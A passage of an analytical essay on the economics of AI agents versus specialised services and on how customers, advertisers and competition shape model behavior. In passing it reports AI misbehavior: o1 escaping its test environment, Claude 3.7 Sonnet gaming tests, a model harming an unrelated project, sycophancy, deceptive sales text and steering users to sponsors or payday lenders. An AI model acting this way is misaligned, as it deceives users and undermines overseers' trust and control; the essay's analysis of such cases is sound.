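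Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes a borderline case between agents and services. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system proposes plans, another predicts how each plan would affect earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits plans into tasks. Each system is a service that doesn't itself pursue higher earnings, but together they do, so the combination behaves like an agent.

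People who argue about general agents and specialised services often confuse how many kinds of task a system can do with whether it acts or only advises.

| | Advises | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task | Translation program | Self-driving car |
| Many kinds of task | Chatbot without access to other software | GPT-6 Astra |

### Drexler's market for services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the main case for services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that buyers want a particular task done, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and care about the quality and price of the result, not whether a single mind produced it. No such service needs every ability an AI could have, so developers can build a separate system for each. They can also build services that develop new services. If a hospital needs an AI for a rare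 kind of scan and nobody sells one, an automated development service can make it. The whole collection could then do anything a single general intelligence could, without any one system having general goals.

Drexler thinks optimization would keep these systems focused, because a developer that optimizes a system for a limited task removes any calculation that doesn't help with it. The parts would then have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He also expects people to keep making the most important decisions. Waiting for a human means losing in missile defense and fast trading, but he argues that in strategy a person has time to choose among options, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can just as well suggest excellent options.

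The case for specialised services assumes that learning one task hardly helps with the next. If so, a system that does a thousand tasks costs about as much as a thousand separate systems and is harder to test. Drexler found it implausible that training a single system by trial and error would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skillful driving. Researchers at the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games.

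Drexler's scheme includes agents that stick to a limited task, such as a self-driving car that only drives. He thought economic competition gave little reason to build an agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals, but he expected somebody to build one anyway, out of ambition, unless others prevented it.

### Branwen's case for agents

The writer Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which compares routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Branwen replied that people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to get good advice about a route.

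His economic argument is mainly about speed. Suppose a person takes up a share h of the time a process needs, and AI makes everything else k times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

If a person's approval takes half the time in a process and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole process is only 1.8 times as fast, and approval takes up 91% of the new total. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI gets better.

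The person may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where teams of people and programs compete, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. Branwen writes that from about 2007, human mistakes, sometimes slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

The argument Branwen considers more important is that agents should also be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data and calculations learns more from them. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. Testing temperatures at random takes on the order of a thousand tests, but always testing the middle of the remaining range takes ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Branwen cites a theoretical result of this kind,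 in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε). His practical example is AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by imitating human games of Go and became superhuman by playing against itself.

Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best advisor. This is true of ability, given enough training, but it leaves out price, and some buyers will pay for a system that cannot act. He also counts a network's internal choices as actions, such as which words in a sentence to focus on. A translation program makes those choices and is still a service. His argument about intelligence is therefore a much stronger case for letting networks control their own calculations than for letting them control a bank account.

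### Carlsmith's incentives and the firms that buy AI

Carlsmith studies systems that make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from power over people and resources. He gives three reasons companies might build them. First, they are useful, because running a business or an experiment means choosing actions by their predicted results. Second, they may be the cheapest to build with available techniques, if the best way to automate many tasks is to train one broadly informed planner and then adjust it. Third, planning may appear as a byproduct in a system that developers trained for something else.

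He puts the most weight on usefulness, but his point about techniques is more original. He says that if people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay as much for fire-resistant ones. Companies might build agents for the same reason, even if no customer asks for one.

Carlsmith is also cautious about his own argument, because he thinks that claims of the form "humans use this ability for the task, so AI will need it too" have a poor track record. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of the world that people might have expected driving to require.

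The forum post *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* argues that most companies that use machine learning use simple models, because competent data scientists don't pick a complicated model where a simple one will do. It adds that making a model larger brings diminishing returns, and that nobody knows how to write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. According to the post, most firms would do better to hire people and buy technology that complements them.

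Few firms would ever train a large model, as the post says, but a firm as small as a bakery can rent a frontier model for a few cents per request. The post also notes that in software a slightly better product can earn far more than its rival, which is a good objection to its own argument. This applies especially to agents. If a job takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 97% of steps right finishes 22% of jobs, and one that gets 98% right finishes 36%.

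### One large cost or many small ones

All four arguments assume that buyers want good results at a low price. They differ on which technology provides this, and mainly on whether one general model is cheaper than many narrow ones.

Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and another $500,000 to adapt to each task, while a narrow system for a single task costs $5 million to develop. Customers use the AI for each task 100 million times before it becomes obsolete. Each use costs one cent more with the general model because it is larger, which adds $1 million per task. Leaving out the running costs that both approaches share, the totals are:

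| Number of tasks | General model | Narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.15 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 1,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 10,000 | $16 billion | $50 billion |

The general model becomes cheaper at about 286 tasks, which is $1 billion divided by the $3.5 million it saves on each.

Once somebody has trained the general model, its $1 billion cost no longer affects the choice for the next task. A new narrow system then costs $4.5 million more to develop and saves a cent per use, so it pays only if people use it more than 450 million times. If the general model's developer adds two cents to the price of each use to recover the cost of training, the threshold for a buyer falls to 150 million. Specialized systems should therefore survive in tasks that people or machines repeat an enormous number of times, such as choosing which advertisement to show, and general models should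 take most of the rest. (The hardware lottery adds to their advantage, since manufacturers now design chips for large neural networks.)

The most important number is the cost of adapting a model to a very different task. Drexler in effect assumes that this costs about as much as building a new system, in which case the general model never earns back its $1 billion. Carlsmith thought adaptation might be cheap. Branwen's position is closer to Drexler's than the titles of their work suggest. He imagined a company whose master network would use what it had learned on thousands of earlier jobs to design a separate model for each customer, which is nearly the same as Drexler's service for developing services.

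This calculation is about breadth and doesn't settle whether a system should act without approval. A company gains from having a person check each decision if

p × d × L > h,

where p is how often the AI makes a mistake, d is the share of mistakes the person catches, L is the loss from a mistake and h is the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs $5 of an employee's time, the AI gets 2% of decisions wrong and the employee catches half of those. If a mistake costs $100, the check saves $1 on average and isn't worth doing. If a mistake costs $100,000, it saves $1,000.

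Branwen can therefore be right about low-stakes decisions and Drexler about high-stakes ones. But as AI improves, p falls, and d may fall too as people lose practice, so checking is worthwhile for fewer and fewer decisions. Drexler's best reply is that strategic choices depend on what people want as well as on avoiding mistakes, and a more accurate AI doesn't remove the need to ask them.

### Agents in use

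By 2026 the leading developers had settled on general models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says Claude Code "defined the era of coding agents", and Claude Code runs on the same models as the Claude chatbot. The revenue from coding helps pay for a model that Anthropic also sells for other work, as expected from the shared-cost calculation.

Developers also make their models act more independently because users want it and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page argues that developers couldn't choose to build docile tools even if they wanted to, because training for effectiveness also produces initiative. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is only modest evidence for Carlsmith's byproduct argument,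 because OpenAI had trained o1 to keep working on hard problems.

Teams of agents look more like what Drexler described. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that "agentic" workflows organize task-focused behavior. He is judging his own forecast, but other evidence supports him. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research tool in which a lead model divides a question among several helpers that search in parallel. On the company's internal test, the team did 90% better than a single agent. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so it was worth running only for valuable questions.

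However, the lead model and its helpers were all versions of Claude. They had separate roles, instructions and limits, as services do, but nobody had trained a separate system from scratch for each role. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models had shown how one system can have broad abilities, and that this weakened his argument considerably, though not decisively. By 2025 he was writing in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

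Routing between models has elements of both views. Drexler had proposed representing tasks and services as points in a many-dimensional space, so that a program could send each task to the nearest suitable service. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT gained a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasons at length. But Drexler had expected the services to specialise in areas such as vision or planning. OpenAI's router mainly decided how much computation to use on each question, which is the kind of choice Branwen wanted AI systems to make.

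### Language models and robots

Robots are a harder test for general models, because moving a hand has little in common with writing text. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practiced five times and kept only its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

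GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

These results cover only language models, so they don't show whether a specialized controller would have done better. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) makes that comparison. In its index of robot control, language models rank first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. This is the clearest evidence against Drexler's technical assumption, since the same models also hold conversations. But before these models learned by trial and error, developers trained them to predict enormous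 amounts of text, a method whose power was hard to see when Drexler wrote.

General agents are still expensive to use. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a real two-armed robot and succeeded in 90% of attempts on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost about $5. A laboratory with 20 unusual jobs would gladly pay $100, but a warehouse that moves 10,000 objects a day would pay $50,000 a day, and for that money it could soon develop a specialized controller instead.

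General agents and specialised services can also work together. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that earlier models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that agents may soon be able to operate any robot as a tool, though it warns that they respond slowly and may be less reliable than established robotic systems. The general agent is then a customer for specialised services, and it can use more of them as it gets better at choosing and instructing them.

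### What each side got right

Drexler was right about how companies would organize AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him in Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services rather than one inscrutable, independent agent. Drexler also foresaw that developers would train agents centrally and copy the results to all of them. He was wrong about what would be cheapest to produce, so he didn't foresee how few underlying models there would be.

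Branwen was right that customers would pay for systems that act, and that models would be more capable if they controlled their own calculations. His essay is less useful for predicting how much authority people will give agents when mistakes could be serious, since he accepted that law and the fear of disasters might slow or stop agents.

Carlsmith put the most weight on usefulness, but his argument about available techniques explains more of what happened. The cheapest known way to get a good translator or programmer turned out to be training a model on much of the internet, which also teaches it how companies, governments and AI developers work. The forum post correctly predicted that ordinary firms wouldn't train such models, but overlooked that they could rent them.

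In early 2019, a forecaster who knew every budget, wage and competitor could have defended either Drexler's view or Branwen's, because the answer depended on the cost of adapting a model to new tasks, which nobody had measured. A first measurement came in 2020 with GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions. This required no further training, so adaptation cost almost nothing for some tasks. After that, the same economic reasoning favored general models fairly clearly, but forecasters still couldn't use it to predict when agents would become reliable, because that depended on how quickly the error rate would fall.

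## How customers and advertisers shape the way AI systems behave

The thought experiment about two worlds with the same AI model suggested that the model's behavior would come to depend on whether customers or advertisers paid for it. If real markets work this way, a forecaster who knows who pays a developer, and for what, should be able to predict how its model treats people.

### Barnett's argument

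*AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* (Barnett, 2024), written before Barnett co-founded Mechanize, argues that developers' own values will play a relatively minor role in what AI systems value. Some people expected the team that builds the first human-level AI to decide its values, but Barnett doubted that any such system would be meaningfully "first", because AI becomes more general and capable in small steps. Companies that ignore what customers want usually lose to companies that don't, and laws constrain them all. These forces had already shaped commercial products such as GPT-4, and he saw no strong reason why they should stop shaping more capable systems. He concluded that people who want AI to have good values should worry less about Sam Altman's character and more about markets and institutions.

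The argument assumes that developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims they intend. Barnett also concedes that frontier AI has such large economies of scale that only a few firms may survive, leaving customers with few alternatives. He adds that, in the extreme case, a government could take over and monopolize AI development, and that developers may become rich enough to have far more political power than an ordinary company. He thinks these are reasons to care somewhat about developers' motives, but that customers and regulators are still the better first guess at what will shape how AI systems behave.

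The customer and the user are often different people, a difficulty Barnett doesn't discuss. A travel site pays for the model it rents to advise travelers, and advertisers pay for a free chatbot. Barnett's reasoning implies that these models will suit whoever pays, and will treat users well only as far as the payer needs them to.

### What each way of paying rewards

AI companies earn money from subscribers who pay a flat fee, businesses that pay by the token, and advertisers. Each source of revenue gives a company a reason to want different behavior from its model.

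| Who pays | The developer earns more when | Good effect on behavior | Bad effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers, by the month | People renew but ask for little | Answers worth paying for again | Short, cheap answers |
| Businesses, by the token | Customers send more work | Accuracy on work they can check | Padding, and loyalty to the business over its own customers |
| Advertisers, by the view or click | People chat more, especially about things to buy | Free access for everyone | Flattery and steering |

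Suppose each request costs the developer one cent. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and makes 300 requests leaves $17 for other costs, while one who makes more than 2,000 requests causes a loss. The developer therefore wants subscribers to value the service without using it all day. If advertisers pay two cents per request instead, the developer makes a cent of profit on each one and benefits most when people use the service all day.

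Padding is less of a danger than the table might suggest, because businesses compare what a finished task costs them. Rijo reported that Anthropic's stock market filing advertises a 40% lower cost per task for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer whose customers couldn't switch would have less reason to cut the tokens it bills for.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT. Fortune reported that many people in the industry had long considered this inevitable, because frontier models cost so much to run. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, though it already showed ads in the AI summaries in its search results.

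OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, for logged-in adults who use the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the limits the company placed on itself. Ads are labeled, appear separately from the answer and don't influence it. Advertisers never see conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. During the test, OpenAI would show no ads to users it believed were under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. It uses the topic of the conversation and past chats to choose ads. Free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

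Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same day, after two years as a researcher working on safety policies and on how the company builds and prices its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarizes her essay explaining why. She doesn't object to advertising itself and expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but she worried that later versions wouldn't, because ad revenue would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules." People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and that record would be very useful for manipulating them. She pointed out that Facebook had also begun by promising users control over their data.

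Hitzig wanted companies to use profits from business customers to pay for free users, or to accept outside oversight with real power over how they use data. She also suggested putting the data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she also said that OpenAI was already optimizing for engagement and had made the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings.

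Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that weekend promising that ads were coming to AI, "but not to Claude." Anthropic gives up little revenue by promising this, since it has far fewer consumers than OpenAI. Altman replied that OpenAI would never run ads as intrusive as the ones the commercials depicted, and that advertising funds access for people who can't afford a subscription.

ChatGPT's ad business has since grown quickly. It reached a run rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October the business had served more than 100,000 advertisers and covered 89 countries, and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The run rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads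 Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

These run rates suggest that ads will bring in a little under $1 billion in 2026. In January, OpenAI reportedly expected "low billions."

Before the holidays, OpenAI's ads earned about $1.70 a year per weekly user, while a Plus subscriber pays $240, as much as the ads earned from roughly 140 average users. Many weekly users see no ads, so those who do bring in more than the average. Advertising was about 4% of OpenAI's total run rate, too little to make advertisers its most important customers. But it doubled between the end of August and late November, while the total was flat for the last two of those months. That gives OpenAI good reason to favor advertising.

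Advertisers also want more from ChatGPT's ads. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that ad agencies were complaining online that the ads weren't performing a few days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate. If Hitzig is right, the pressure to loosen the rules will come from complaints like these.

By October, OpenAI was still keeping ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate software that turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a specially trained language model to read the chat and nominate candidates. An auction follows, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). In February, OpenAI had said that it would show the most relevant ad first. Auctions normally also consider advertisers'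 bids, so bids have probably gained some influence over which ad appears, though not over the answer.

This separation stops advertisers from influencing answers directly, but advertising could still influence them indirectly. Ad revenue rises with the number of conversations, so OpenAI could profit from training the answering model to keep people talking, even if that model never receives information about advertisers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* makes the related criticism that users can't check whether a company has tuned its answers, because they can't see its training data or methods.

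OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is reassuring about the ads people can see, but it is weak evidence about the model's answers, because people tend to trust a model more when it flatters them.

### Why flattery sells

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The best-documented case began long before ChatGPT had ads. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chat model, and the new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

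In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that, for one model update, it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

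Developers can detect preferences of this kind even when they are very weak. If users compare two versions of a model a million times and favor the more flattering one 51% of the time, the result is one percentage point above an even split. Chance alone would typically shift it by only about 0.05 points, so the developer can be practically certain that the preference is real. No individual user would notice such a small difference, but a company that always keeps the version people prefer will accumulate many of them.

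In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how people respond to it. They gave 11 leading models three sets of questions and statements, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Even when the forum had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

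They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the affirming model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) adds that participants considered both models equally objective.

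Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem of AI flattery. Their experiments support this for advice on personal conflicts, but measured only what people said they would do after one conversation. Someone whose marriage gets worse over six months of flattering advice might stop asking for it. The experiments also had no neutral model for comparison, so some of the preference for flattering models may reflect a dislike of criticism.

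The research team also found that a model becomes more critical when it has to begin its answer with "wait a minute." If such a simple change helps, weak incentives probably explain more of the remaining sycophancy than technical difficulty does.

### Character.AI

Companion apps show most clearly what kind of AI behavior a business built on attention rewards, because the conversation is the whole product. Character.AI, founded by two former Google engineers, let people talk for hours with invented characters and made its money from ads and a subscription of about $10 a month. In October 2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNBC that the company had about 20 million monthly users and expected to end the year with an annual revenue run rate of $50 million. That is about $2.50 per user per year, only slightly more than ChatGPT's ads earned per user a year later.

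A Florida mother sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, and other families later sued too. In November 2025 the company stopped offering open-ended chats to people under 18. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, with a bid of a little over $32 million. The company had once been valued at more than $1 billion.

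The product's failure is weak evidence that the market punished it for being harmful. Bereaved families brought the lawsuits, and there is little sign that users left because the characters were too engaging. Low revenue per user, legal costs and competition from general chatbots could each explain much of the failure. Even if the harm did contribute, the market took years to respond.

The bankruptcy also gives some support to Hitzig's worry about archives of private conversations, because a company's promise about data is less reliable if the company can run out of money. Character.AI says that adult users' data will move to the new owner along with the service, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats.

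### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models directly on commercial and political success. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the simulated people preferred. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

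The table gives results for that variant. Extra wins are the percentage points above a 50% win rate in direct comparisons with the untrained model. The last two columns give the share of texts with false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Extra wins | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
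| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the original product description didn't mention the material. The gains also held with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

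The effect is less dramatic than the summary of *Moloch's Bargain* suggests. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it mentions is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row, and it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception from a different training run. Competition is also a poor explanation for why Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate, because they won almost no additional customers. Training a model on its own writing may encourage embellishment whether or not it sells. Training the same models on randomly chosen versions of their writing would help separate this effect from that of competition.

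Nobody asked these models to lie, but the simulated customers couldn't check claims and slightly preferred the more attractive ones, which was often enough to make the models do so.

### Sponsored recommendations

Advertising is more powerful when the model promotes the product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a large catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five frontier models. They had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored." Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, and participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

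| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| High placement in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in the chatbot's list, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

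If a publisher paid a dollar for each sponsored book, a hundred customers would bring in about $27 with placement alone and $61 with persuasion. That difference is a measure of what OpenAI gives up by keeping ads out of its answers. The separation also protects users, since listing sponsored books first didn't significantly increase how often people chose them compared with search. Labels protected users much less. They reduced the share choosing sponsored books from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop too small to rule out chance.

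The experiment provides little evidence about harm, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. Participants the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After learning of the promotion, about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups changed their minds and took the money.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models favor sponsors when this clearly hurts the customer. It repeated an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which models act as assistants on a travel site and their instructions mention that certain airlines are sponsors. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and a comparable one cost $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate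 fell to 1.0%.

That result is encouraging for people who know to ask for a table. But in the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people facing a persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, and people who suspect nothing have no reason to ask. Maier and colleagues also told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and had users describe money troubles. The ten models mentioned the lenders or their loans in 95.8% of these conversations, and two OpenAI models did so every time.

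As Barnett would predict, these models catered to a customer, but that customer was the travel site or the lender rather than the user. With the same instructions, the rate of recommending the expensive flight ranged from 17% for a Microsoft model to 81% for an Alibaba model, so developers can train a model to be much less willing to sell against the user's interests. Whether they do so depends partly on whether businesses would switch to a more obedient model.

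### Customers who check the answers

Many paying customers want accuracy rather than flattery. A programmer runs the code and sees whether it works. An insurer loses money if an AI system leads it to pay a claim it should have refused, and an airline may have to honor a discount that its chatbot made up. These customers notice errors and can switch to another provider.

A developer's mix of customers should therefore help predict how its models behave. Suppose making a model more willing to contradict people raises revenue from businesses by 1% and lowers revenue from casual users by 2%. A developer that earns 80% of its revenue from businesses and the rest from casual users would gain 0.8% of its total revenue and lose 0.4%, so it would make the change. If it earned 80% from casual users instead, it would gain 0.2% and lose 1.6%, so it wouldn't. On this reasoning, Anthropic has more to gain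 than OpenAI from a model that contradicts its users.

A developer can give each group a different version of a model, which weakens that prediction. The same model can be blunt in a coding tool and warm in a chat app if the developer changes its instructions or adds a little training. Accuracy in one market then doesn't help users in the other. The revenue mix matters most for traits that are expensive to vary between products, such as how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

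Even casual users have some power. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because people found its obvious flattery embarrassing and posted examples online. But OpenAI would probably have kept a model that agreed with users a little too often in the neutral, academic tone that Stanford University describes.

### When training misses its target

Developers cannot always produce the behavior their customers reward, even in coding, where customers' wishes are unusually clear. Programmers want software that works, and developers train models to pass tests. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote programs that recognized the tests and returned the expected answers without solving the problem. No customer wanted this, but the training had rewarded it. Anthropic reported that its next models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts, so commercial pressure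 partly corrected the problem, but only after customers had received the flawed model.

More capable models can fail in more serious ways. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an account of a July test in which an Anthropic model took harmful actions against a real software project unrelated to the test. Customer preferences seem unlikely to explain this behavior.

Such failures can occur because a model may learn the desired behavior only in situations like those it trained on. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A developer can therefore satisfy customers in the situations they usually see and still know little about how the model will behave in unusual ones.

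Customers are badly placed to correct rare failures. If a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, a business that gives it 1,000 tasks a year has about a 1% chance of seeing this in any year, so it is unlikely to pay extra for a safer model. The developer handles perhaps a billion tasks and faces about 10,000 such incidents, so it has much better information than its customers. How it uses that information depends on how much of the damage it has to pay for.

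Market pressure therefore predicts common, visible behavior, such as tone, speed and accuracy on everyday work, better than it predicts rare, high-stakes behavior. Barnett's claim applies only if alignment is solved, so it doesn't cover the cases that worry safety researchers most.

### Who chooses the objective

In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) defines AI as systems that maximize a measurable objective. He argues that whoever controls the data, compute, expertise and energy used to produce AI chooses that objective. In language models, the owner's values enter most directly after the initial training on text, when the company has people rate answers by criteria it has written. Kasy's example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time in 2025 produced far-right and antisemitic posts.

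This is compatible with Barnett's view as long as the owner needs customers. An owner who has to earn back the cost of compute will choose an objective that people pay for, but one with enough money from elsewhere can choose whatever objective he likes. Musk is unusually rich, so Grok is a poor guide to the typical company. Kasy also argues that AI is usually controversial because people disagree about the chosen objective, and that failures to achieve it get too much attention. This argument fits targeted advertising well, but not the July test, where the conduct served nobody's objective.

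Barnett's remaining premise is that markets will keep shaping AI as it becomes more general. He thinks many people wrongly expect market influence to end when "general" AI replaces "narrow" AI, after which only its creators' intentions will count. Events since 2024 mostly support him. Models have become far more general, and companies still sell them and change them in response to complaints.

Customers might lose their influence over how the best models behave if developers stopped selling them. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, some of whom fear that the strongest models are unsafe to release, were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. The users would then be the developer's own researchers, who might notice errors that the public would miss. But they are a small group with a shared interest in fast research, and nobody outside the company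 could reject the model by refusing to pay for it.

Customers' reactions would also come too late. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every two months, uses each one to help build the next, and sells it after eight months. By the time the public first complains about a model, the company has used it, directly or indirectly, to help build four successors. Any rule about internal use would have to come from the company or the law. EconoTimes mentions one such rule at Anthropic, whose staff must wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research.

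A commenter on Barnett's essay makes the more fundamental objection that states and property owners can constrain companies today because states have a monopoly on force. Powerful AI could upset that monopoly before it replaces human labor, and developers would have the expertise and a head start. A developer might then no longer need customers' money or have to obey regulators, and both groups would lose their influence over it.

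Barnett partly allows for this when he concedes that developers may gain disproportionate power, but he treats it as a modest correction. He would be right if several developers remained close competitors and kept selling their best systems. But if one pulled far ahead and could earn more by using its AI than by renting it out, the values of the people running that company would matter much more than he expects.

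## Competition, spending on safety and losses borne by others

A developer's spending on preventing rare disasters depends partly on who would pay for the damage. An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction, such as the smoke that a factory's neighbors breathe. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm, and competition can make them spend even less.

### A loss larger than the company

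A release can be good for a company and bad for society. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and releasing a new model would add $2 billion to its expected profit but carry a 0.1% chance of a disaster that costs the public $10 trillion. Even if a court orders the company to pay for all the damage, limited liability protects the shareholders' other property, so they can lose only what the company is worth.

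| Expected value | For the company | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Possible disaster | −$0.5 billion (0.1% of $500 billion) | −$10 billion (0.1% of $10 trillion) |
| Total | $1.5 billion | −$8 billion |

This company would release the model at any risk below 0.4%, but society would be better off only if the risk were below 0.02%. The company also has too little reason to make the model safer. Halving the risk would be worth $5 billion to society but only $250 million to the company, so the company won't do the work if it costs $1 billion.

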